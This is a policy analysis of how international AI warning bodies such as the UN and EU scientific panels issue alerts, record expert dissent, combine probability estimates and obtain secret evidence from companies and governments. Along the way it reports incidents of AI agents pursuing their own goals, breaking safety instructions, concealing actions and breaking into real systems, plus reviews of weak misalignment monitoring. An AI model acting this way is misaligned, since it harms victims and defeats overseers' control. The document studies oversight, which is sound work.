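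The panel concluded that the people responsible had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for an international warning body.

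The members declined to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, because they thought no reliable estimate existed. They added that this uncertainty was not evidence of safety. Their restraint is understandable, but governments deciding on precautions need at least a range. The panel could have asked each member for an estimate and published the spread, as Bamber and his colleagues did for ice sheets, without presenting any single figure as the truth.

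The panel also made no recommendations. Its brief described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage their risks and left governments to choose. But the panel's own press release quoted one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that existing safeguards needed adapting and new ones were also needed. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, then presented this as a call from the whole panel, so readers may have thought the brief made a recommendation.

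Any effect of the brief on governments is hard to identify. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of the US Congress had demanded urgent action in August, so they did not need the brief to alert them. The panel timed its release for the week when world leaders gather at the UN, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. His presence shows that the panel can reach senior diplomats, but not that any government changed its plans because of the brief.

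In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel blamed the wrong thing, because the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few limits. They would rather make companies liable for such failures than treat them as a technical mystery. They also object to reading the agents' written reasoning as though a humanlike mind had produced it. The panel had stated that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour followed from corporate choices. The critics thought the rest of its brief was inconsistent with that statement.

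The two explanations are compatible, and the panel gave some weight to both, but the emphasis affects who should receive the warning. If poor security was the main cause, the warning should go first to whoever can hold OpenAI to account. Every developer that uses the same training method needs the warning if that method was the cause. Researchers had seen conflicting goals in other systems, so the panel had good reason to address all these developers, but it could have been plainer about which of OpenAI's decisions had made the incident possible.

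Oweke points out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel sensibly responded by labelling the brief an "advance unedited version" and promising to keep earlier versions online as it updated the text. A warning body could do the same when it has to choose between publishing early and checking everything. But 67 days would have been far too slow if the agents had still been spreading.

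### The EU's qualified alert

The EU panel can warn an office that has power over the developer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. At least four-fifths of its members should come from the EU or closely associated countries. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider during their term, and that their declarations of interest will be public. Both rules are stricter than those the UN panel has announced.

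The European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the legal test for "systemic risk". Meeting that test brings extra duties for the model's developer, and the law presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

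Panel members can prepare an alert at any time. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern. If the panel adopts it, the alert goes through a secure interface to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission informs a board of member states and may then demand documents from the developer or test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

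The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, which could give the panel unpublished evidence that the UN panel has no legal means of obtaining. But the Commission "may" investigate after an alert and does not have to, so a Type B failure, in which the warning arrives and nobody acts, remains possible.

The European Union's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of all the panel's members to approve an alert, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. Members who do not vote still count toward the total, so if only 40 reply to an urgent request in August, 31 of them must agree, which is more than three-quarters. The panel's rules of procedure have to cover voting by silence, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel allowed this for alerts, absent members would make an alert easier to pass, not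 harder.

The European Union (2025) justifies the majority rule by the consequences an alert could have for a developer. This concern is fair, because without the rule a small group of members could start an investigation that damaged a company's business. The drawback is that 24 alarmed experts out of 60 could not send an alert, even if they included everyone who understood the danger. Charles Allen, who correctly warned in 1990 that Iraq would invade Kuwait, would have lost such a vote.

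The law requires only that members have "reason to suspect" a risk. A member who sees a one in ten chance of serious harm could reasonably vote yes on that standard, but will vote no if they think they are deciding whether the model is dangerous. The panel should settle which question members are voting on before its first contested case, because requiring them to conclude that a model is dangerous would set a far higher alarm threshold than the law does.

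The EU panel is structured as an assessment committee, and its members advise as well as issue alerts. The alerts are more like the work of a warning staff, because they are explicit and go to a named recipient. According to the European Union's *Article 90*, the power to issue alerts took effect on 2 August 2026, 17 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The power is too new to judge how well it works, and outsiders may not learn of an alert immediately because the panel sends alerts through a secure channel.

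The procedure may also have a gap for loss-of-control risks. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI was training and testing the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. If they ran on unreleased models, it is doubtful that the panel could have issued an alert about them.

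## How disagreement is recorded or lost

The UN's AI panel publishes what its members broadly agree on, while the EU's panel counts votes. These rules can matter as much as the evidence, because the same opinions can produce a warning under one rule and a reassurance under another.

### What each rule tells a reader

A body that requires unanimity publishes only what every member accepts, so one objector can block any stronger claim. Readers can be confident that no member thinks the published claims are too strong, but they do not learn which members would have supported stronger ones.

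Many scientific bodies require only general agreement and add a disclaimer that members need not endorse every point. A lone objector then cannot formally block anything, although drafters may soften a sentence to keep that person's signature. The reader learns that members disagree, but often not what they disagree about or how many are on each side. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition of the AI Safety Report, identified some of the disputed questions. It reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. It did not give the number of experts who held each view, so readers could not tell whether "some" meant a few people or half the field.

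Under majority voting, no single member can block a decision. But unless the body publishes the count, outsiders can't tell a vote of 21 to 19 from one of 40 to none.

Objectors can also add a dissent note or a minority report, neither of which changes the text or lets a lone objector block it. A dissent note takes only a few lines. Ireland's nominee to the interim report's advisory panel used one to object that the report's tone was too negative. A minority report is a separate document that takes longer to write but has room for evidence, so readers can judge the objection on its merits.

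Finally, a body can stop looking for agreement, ask every member for a probability and publish all the answers.

### Forty experts and one threshold

Suppose 40 experts have to tell governments how likely an AI disaster is in the next two years. Ten of them put the chance at 20 per cent, twenty at 3 per cent and ten at 0.1 per cent. The governments have worked out that a precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 5 per cent.

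| Rule | What the panel might publish | Above 5 per cent? | What one objector can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The chance is at least 0.1 per cent | No | Any stronger claim |
| General agreement with a disclaimer | The chance is about 3 per cent | No | Nothing formally |
| Majority vote on whether the chance is above 5 per cent | No, by 30 votes to 10 | No | Nothing |
| Dissent note | About 3 per cent, but ten members think it is 20 per cent | Only for the dissenters | Nothing |
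| Minority report | Two texts, one arguing for 3 per cent and one for 20 per cent | Depends which text the reader believes | Nothing |
| Every member's probability | All 40 answers, with a mean of 6.5 per cent | Yes, if the reader uses the mean | Nothing |

The median, the middle answer when all 40 are in order, is 3 per cent. The mean is (10 × 20 + 20 × 3 + 10 × 0.1) ÷ 40, or about 6.5 per cent. Five of those 6.5 points come from the ten most worried members. The experts hold the same opinions in every row, so whether governments receive a warning depends only on the reporting rule.

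Even a body that requires unanimity could publish the last row. Members who disagree about the probability can still approve a sentence that accurately lists their estimates, because approving it doesn't require them to accept anyone else's estimate.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, found a similar gap. It asked them to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and then to estimate the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. A government with a threshold of 7 per cent would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

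### Choosing an average

The right way to combine probabilities depends on why they differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works this out for two sources and checks the results in computer simulations where the true probability is known. For example, one source might report 30 per cent and the other 80. If only one of two interpretations can be right, and each is equally likely, the answer is the plain average, 55 per cent. If both sources began at 50 per cent and then saw independent evidence, the answer is 63 per cent. Several of the formulas give the same answer on whether the probability is above one half, so a test at that threshold would not distinguish them. Warning bodies usually use much lower thresholds, where the choice of formula can reverse the decision.

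AI experts have mostly read the same research and disagree about how to interpret it, which favours using the mean of their estimates. The mean also suits the comparison of expected costs, because a government that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should put the probability of the disaster at 6.5 per cent.

But equal weighting gives great power to whoever chooses the members. If people with the middle view replaced four of the ten most worried experts, the mean would fall to 4.8 per cent and the warning would disappear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. A panel with few safety researchers would therefore probably report a lower number. It is harder to say whether that number would be less accurate, because people who are already worried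 may be more likely to study safety.

Statisticians often average the odds on a logarithmic scale instead, which brings the panel's estimate down to about 2.2 per cent. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) points out that this kind of average is sensitive to probabilities near zero. If the ten sceptics had said 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1, the combined figure would drop to 0.7 per cent, while the plain mean would stay at 6.5. A body that adopted this formula might not notice that a single member could bring the combined figure to zero by answering exactly zero, whatever the other 39 thought.

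In forecasting tournaments, researchers have improved on the logarithmic average by pushing it further from 50 per cent, since each forecaster usually knows only part of the evidence. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested such a method on forecasts that more than 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical events. For a rare danger, the adjustment lowers the estimate. Multiplying the panel's average log-odds by 1.5 would turn 2.2 per cent into 0.3 per cent. Unlike tournament organisers, a panel estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster has no results against which to check the size of the adjustment.

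The plain mean has a weakness too. A member who privately believed 3 per cent but answered 100 would raise the mean by 2.4 points but leave the median unchanged. Publishing all 40 answers is the best protection, because readers could see the outlier and calculate whichever average they preferred.

### The dissents over Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies recorded dissents in their main estimate of Iraq's weapons. The dissenters were right about the most important piece of nuclear evidence.

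US intelligence agencies learned in 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Department of Energy, where the government's main nuclear experts worked, thought they were for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official inquiry into the intelligence failure, the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

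Most of the agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department dissented. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion on other grounds. After the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme since 1991 and that the tubes were best explained as parts for rockets.

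The dissents reached President Bush but had little effect. National Journal (2006) reported that he received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that described both departments' view of the tubes.

Part of the explanation is how the CIA presented the dispute. It told senior officials that the agencies disagreed, but also that they all agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges. In a paper written before the estimate, it attributed the rocket theory to "some" in the intelligence community. In the same paper, it cited an Army centre that found the theory "highly unlikely", and called the centre the "national experts" on conventional weapons. A reader would not have guessed that the "some" included the government's leading nuclear specialists. The CIA also suggested that the rockets were probably an Iraqi cover story, which made the dissenters' best evidence look like a sign of deception.

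Energy's partial dissent also left State as the only agency opposing the main conclusion. A count of agencies would have shown one against all the rest, although both Energy and State had rejected the evidence that most of the others found compelling.

The dissents were less visible in later documents. A week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released a public version of the estimate, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" between it and the classified original. The public version did not name the departments that disagreed about the tubes, and few members of Congress read the full 92-page classified estimate. State had also doubted reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, some later papers, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration, omitted this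 dissent, and administration officials played down the dissents about the tubes.

The estimate's timing probably made this worse. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate's inquiry, notes that members of Congress requested the estimate in September, after the debate about military action had begun. The agencies had not produced a thorough joint assessment of Iraq's weapons since December 2000. Readers in 2001 would have had less reason to ignore a dissent.

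An AI body could avoid some of these problems by requiring each dissent note to state the dissenters' expertise, the evidence they reject and how the conclusion would change if they were right. The note should also appear in every shorter version of the text, including the press release. These rules would have given Congress a better chance to notice how weak the evidence was, though they would not have persuaded a government that had made up its mind.

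### How the public reacts to visible disagreement

Experts who publish their disagreements may fear that the public will stop believing them. In *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes*, 2,600 Americans each read a mock news article about one of eight scientific disputes, such as the effects of dietary salt. The split among the scientists varied across the articles in 13 steps, from unanimity on one side to unanimity on the other. It affected how much agreement readers perceived, but had less effect on their attitudes to the topic or to science. A 30–10 split on an AI panel might therefore damage public trust less than its members expect.

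Readers may misjudge the count, though. In the experiments in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), every participant saw how many experts on a panel favoured each side, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were less able to tell strong agreement from weak agreement. This is a reason to be careful with minority reports, since one as long as the majority report could make ten dissenters out of 40 look like half the panel.

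Readers' trust in a dissent also depends on who the dissenter is. In one experiment in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants gave a scientist who disputed a claim an average trust rating of 5.5 if the scientist's expertise was relevant and 3.4 if it was not. A conflict of interest lowered the rating from about 5 to 4, although other groups of participants took little notice of such conflicts. An AI panel that published a dissent without the dissenter's field and employer would withhold information that many readers would use.

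Tone and precision also affect trust. Van Witsen's *Scientists behaving badly* summarises work by Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart which found that uncivil disagreement between scientists erodes trust in science. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two studies in which people found information less trustworthy when it only stated that uncertainty existed than when it gave a numerical range. The body would therefore probably lose less trust by writing "Members' estimates run from 0.1 to 20 per cent" than by writing "some members disagreed".

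### The Oxford proposal

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) was published in April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN panel. Its design was meant to give both experts and states a say. Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists, one of them on capabilities and risks, would each report twice a year and could issue ad hoc reports on urgent subjects. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to government or industry would combine the groups' work into an annual report. The working groups and the committee would both follow a norm of including every credible position.

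A council of 40 states would then review the annual report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. The council would try to approve the final text by consensus and, if that failed, by a two-thirds majority. Advisory councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes if their members were unanimous.

The proposal's norm of including every credible position would keep the 20 per cent estimate in the text even though three-quarters of the experts reject it. A single government could not delete that estimate, whereas it could in a body that approves summaries by consensus. The working groups would publish their reports as preliminary drafts as soon as they approved them, so a warning could come out before any state voted on it.

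It is less certain that the ad hoc reports would be fast, because Morse and colleagues give the working groups' decision rule as consensus in one place but list a two-thirds majority for approving working group reports in another. Under consensus, one specialist out of 20 could hold up an urgent draft. A two-thirds majority would be safer for a group whose main advantage is speed.

The greater danger is that 27 of the council's 40 states, a two-thirds majority, could replace an accurate finding with a false one. IPCC authors can refuse a sentence that misstates the science, but under the Oxford rules that majority could overrule the experts. States and the two advisory councils could record dissent in a footnote, but the experts whose sentence was changed could not. Fourteen states could also block the report until they got changes that they lacked the votes to make directly.

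A majority that large is plausible. The developing countries that negotiate together at the UN make up about 69 per cent of its members, which would give them 28 seats on a council with the same proportions. They do not always vote together, and Morse and colleagues would reserve some influence for countries with advanced AI. But the two-thirds rule offers little protection when a finding is inconvenient for a large bloc, as the figures on emissions by income group were in Berlin.

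The council could keep most of its political value if it printed the experts' original sentence beside any amended one and listed the states that voted for the change. States could then disown a finding without hiding it. They should not be able to amend a probability, because a vote of governments adds no evidence about how likely an event is.

The UN General Assembly chose a different structure in August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) put no council of states above the panel's experts, set no voting threshold and did not mention dissent. The panel could document its disagreements, as Tucker and colleagues wanted, by adopting the Oxford norm on credible positions, and it could do so without any government's permission.

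### An excuse to wait, or a loss of trust

The main argument against publishing dissent is that governments will use it to justify inaction. A minister who doesn't want to pay for a precaution can quote the ten experts who put the chance at 0.1 per cent and call for more research, which would be harder to do if the panel were united.

But such a minister could usually find a sceptic outside the panel. Published numbers also make the excuse easier to challenge than a vague admission that experts disagree, because someone who cites the ten sceptics has to explain why they are more credible than the ten who said 20 per cent, or the twenty in the middle. The Iraq estimate does not settle the matter, since it involved a government that wanted to act, and dissent may be more useful to one that wants to delay.

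One argument for disclosing disagreement is that people will stop trusting a body if they discover that it hid one. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on a related question. In November 2020, 328 British adults were asked to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60 per cent effective. The others read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the official equally. Everyone then learned of better research that put the figure nearer 40 per cent. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell by about a third of a standard deviation more among those who had read the single figure. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further.

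The effect was modest, the announcement was imaginary, and the official had overstated the precision of a figure rather than hidden a split among experts. The result still suggests that admitting uncertainty at the start can do little harm and soften the reaction to bad news later. Hiding a split would be risky for a panel of 40 people in any case, because any member could leak it. Somebody leaked the American estimate on Yugoslavia almost at once, and a newspaper would be keen to report that a quarter of an AI panel had privately put the chance of disaster at one in five.

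Hiding a dissent also risks more than publishing it. A government can exploit a published dissent to weaken one warning, but a panel caught hiding one loses credibility for everything it publishes afterwards, including its reassurances. An international AI body should therefore publish its members' estimates. It could leave names off the individual probabilities, so that employers and governments cannot punish members for an unwelcome number, but require anyone who writes a dissent note to sign it.

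Recording dissent need not delay an urgent warning, because the body could issue the warning first and add the estimates and notes within a few days. It could also agree in advance to tell governments whenever at least a quarter of its members put a danger at more than twice the alarm threshold, even if the majority thinks no warning is needed. In the example, that rule would let ministers see the 20 per cent estimate without requiring the other 30 experts to endorse it.

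## Secret evidence from companies and governments

Publishing every member's estimate is most useful when the members have seen the important evidence. In AI, companies and governments keep much of that evidence secret, so a warning body has to persuade them to share it and then persuade everyone else to believe a conclusion they cannot fully check.

### What the body would need to see

The most worrying system at any time may be one the public cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were already using the stronger one, Model 2, to write software and generate training data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Outsiders could not test that claim without the company's permission, and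 most would not have known the model existed if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

Developers also hold their unpublished test results and the logs of what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it can be to find an incident even with full access to the logs. The company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases where its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed some records. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent testing organisation, and found a fourth break-in from January. They then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

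So preparing evidence for an outsider helped the company find something it had missed. But a warning body would need search tools, computing power and people who knew what to search for, as well as permission to look. A person reading one record a minute, day and night, would need about 900 years to read 481 million of them.

Governments hold different evidence. Their intelligence services may know that a foreign group has stolen a model or is trying to use one to make a weapon, and their testing institutes may have tried a model before its release. Victims of an incident can also be a source, as Hugging Face was when it disclosed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July.

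### Originator control

Intelligence services share secrets under a rule called originator control, which lets whoever supplied the information decide who else may see or use it. Suppose the United States tells an international AI body that somebody has stolen a model, and France adds that a criminal group is running it. The staff may show each report only to the countries its supplier approves. A warning that combines the two can go only to countries both suppliers have approved, unless a supplier agrees to wider sharing or the staff can remove the details that would expose a source.

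The rule protects informants and surveillance methods, and without it many intelligence services would share nothing. It is also why they share less as membership widens. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with ten members, 33 per cent with 40 and 86 per cent with all 193 UN members. The intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims, cited in Ballast's study of NATO, argues that the least trusted member of a group generally determines the quality of what the others share.

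NATO's members withhold a great deal of intelligence even though a treaty commits them to defend one another. In the Kosovo war of 1999, the United States met about 95 per cent of the alliance's intelligence needs, largely with its satellites, drones and reconnaissance aircraft. Ballast reports that this experience convinced the Americans that NATO's own intelligence structures did not need strengthening. When Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former deputy head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, became NATO's first intelligence chief in late 2016, his American deputy told him that he would see only material releasable to NATO, not everything the United States had.

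Sharing intelligence with some countries can also upset others. Some NATO members' civilian services objected when military colleagues shared intelligence about the Baltic region with Sweden and Finland, which had not yet joined the alliance. Sharing intelligence slowly can also cause mistrust, as it did between France and the United States during the 2011 air campaign in Libya.

NATO's fusion centre in England has a partial workaround for the problem. Each participating country can have a small room outside the main building with a secure line to its capital. From there, its staff can ask for a version of a secret report that the centre is allowed to use. Gordon writes that the rooms are deliberately uncomfortable so that people spend most of their time with their foreign colleagues. Ballast suggests that NATO stop pressing members to share their most sensitive secrets with everyone and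 let smaller groups of trusted allies work together on particular subjects.

An AI body could do the same, but its inner group would then know things the other members did not. The United States and China are unlikely to join the same inner group, although their companies build almost all the leading models.

Companies keep secrets for commercial reasons, which may be easier to accommodate. An informant may need protection for decades, but a test result may have little commercial value after a year if the developer has since replaced the model. The body could ask developers to agree that their control over such results will end after twelve months unless they give a reason to extend it. Training methods would probably need longer protection because they can remain useful for several generations of models.

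### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a redacted public version and a fuller private one. METR has read both, so its reviews provide rare evidence of how much the withheld material matters.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public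 version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason the risk is low matters as much as the conclusion that it is low. If the models' limited ability keeps the risk low, the reassurance will stop being valid as the models improve. Someone who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

Anthropic had the right to redact or even veto that review and did neither. METR made small wording changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. But the review drew only on the private version of the report, so METR could not check that version against the company's own records.

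METR had far more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic also redacted much more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

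METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied this assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. Anthropic had also said that these models had not crossed its own early warning threshold, but METR thought they might already have done so.

The threshold was twice the pace of progress before AI began to help. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report on this point. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

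The public statement was as consistent with a speed-up of 1.3 as with the central estimate. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for the threshold needed to know how close the company was to it. This is a good reason to give a warning body the underlying numbers, even when it can publish only a range.

A reviewer with private access can still disagree with the organization that granted it. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's February report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. But the public has to trust METR's account of what it saw, and governments would have to trust an international body's account in the same way.

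### The Medicare breach and the duty to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

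An international body that relied on governments for information would have waited just as long, because the affected government had nothing to pass on for about three months.

Several governments now require the largest developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
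| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

These laws would not necessarily have helped Australia. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a foreign database and hurt nobody would probably fall outside both definitions. Compulsory reports also go to the authority that made the rule, which may not be in the victim's country.

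None of the three laws gives an international body a right to the reports. California may forward them to its governor and legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary with the names removed, but this will come too late for most warnings. The European Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. A warning body is not a regulator, so it would probably need a new agreement or an amendment to the law.

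A quicker route would be for developers to promise to send the body a copy of every incident report they file, and to tell the government of any country where the incident did damage. They may hesitate because a report can be used against them in court. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. Participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk in good faith, and a neutral organisation to receive reports. Their model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines and others had been reluctant to share information directly with the regulator. A warning body that cannot fine or sue anyone would be well suited to receiving such reports.

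The legal protection should cover the act of reporting and leave the developer liable for the harm. Otherwise a company could escape liability for a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

### Six ways to handle confidential evidence

A body can avoid secret evidence or use it in one of several ways, which differ in how much the public has to take on trust.

| Method | Who sees the evidence | What outsiders can verify |
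|---|---|---|
| Open sources only | Everyone | All the evidence and reasoning |
| Cleared members | Members whom the supplying government has vetted | Which members had access, and how their estimates compare with the others' |
| Secure reading room | Members or staff who visit | Who went, for how long, and what kinds of document they saw |
| National testing institutes | Each institute's testers | The test methods, and whether other institutes got similar results |
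| Public and confidential versions | Readers of the confidential version | The public reasoning, and an independent reader's statement about what is missing |
| Inspection rights | Inspectors | Whether inspections took place and whether anyone refused them |

A body that uses only open sources collects published research, company disclosures and incident reports, tests the models it can buy access to, and publishes everything it relied on. This method is safe and credible, but its warnings often come late. Ballast urges NATO to use more open material and quotes an American general's claim that such material provides 90 per cent of intelligence. The share is probably lower for frontier AI, where the best evidence may concern an unreleased model. The UN panel has this weakness. Its September brief drew heavily on what two companies had chosen to disclose.

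Giving members security clearances takes longer to arrange. A government investigates a member's background, the member signs a secrecy agreement, and officials then show the member selected documents. A government is unlikely to accept a clearance from a rival, so each member might see only one country's secrets. Members who changed their minds after reading something alarming could not explain why to their colleagues.

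The body could reduce this problem by publishing the cleared members' probability estimates separately. If they put a danger at 12 per cent and everyone else put it at 3 per cent, readers would learn that the secret evidence was probably worrying without seeing it. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups had given similar answers before the briefing, so the body should ask everyone for an estimate first. It would also need to watch for companies or governments that showed members only the documents that favoured one conclusion.

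A reading room lets the supplier keep its documents. Visitors leave their phones outside, read under supervision and let the supplier check their notes for secrets before they go. This works for a short intelligence report if people read it. Most members of Congress did not read the intelligence estimate on Iraq.

Evaluators have to search logs, rerun tests and question staff, so a reading room is not enough for AI evidence. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic and saw five passages that the public could not. The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that Anthropic has since gone further, in October giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. An international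 body could ask every leading developer for similar terms. It would have to rotate its evaluators, since people who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions.

National institutes can keep sensitive material inside one country. A developer gives its government's testers access to a model, and the testers run their own tests and tell the international body what they concluded and how confident they are. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that such testers can find and publish uncomfortable results. In August 2026 it reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In October the institute published another report alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting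 incident* (2026), so readers could compare the two accounts.

That incident is also a reason to be careful with testing. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as it normally did then, and the usual safeguards were off. It has since changed that practice.

The body would learn very little from a bare conclusion such as "no serious concern". Each institute should state which version of the model it tested, how long it had for testing, which safeguards were active and what it was not allowed to examine. At least two institutes should test the most capable models separately and record their findings before comparing them. Where only one government has access, outsiders still have to trust that government.

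Writing one report in two versions saves effort, but the public version can easily become more reassuring than the confidential one. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an outside reader has to presume the company did not silently omit the worst. The body should therefore write the confidential version first and make the public one by removing material, never by rewriting the judgements. The probabilities, the alarm threshold and any dissent notes should be the same in both.

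An independent reviewer should then read both versions and say publicly whether the omissions matter. METR did this in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Outsiders cannot confirm that statement, but a leak that proved it false would damage METR's reputation.

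Inspections would give the body its strongest evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country first declares what material it holds. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency's agreements with countries require it to protect industrial secrets, and it may share most of what it learns only with its governing board and staff who need it. A country can reject a particular inspector, which protects it from spies but also gives it a way to obstruct inspections.

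The agency can also use secrets that governments give it. In 1992 its samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites, and in February 1993 the agency's head showed them to the board in a closed session. The board asked for access to the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outsiders could not examine the photographs, but they could judge the refusal for themselves. The agency was also in a stronger position because it had found the discrepancy through its own sampling before it received the photographs.

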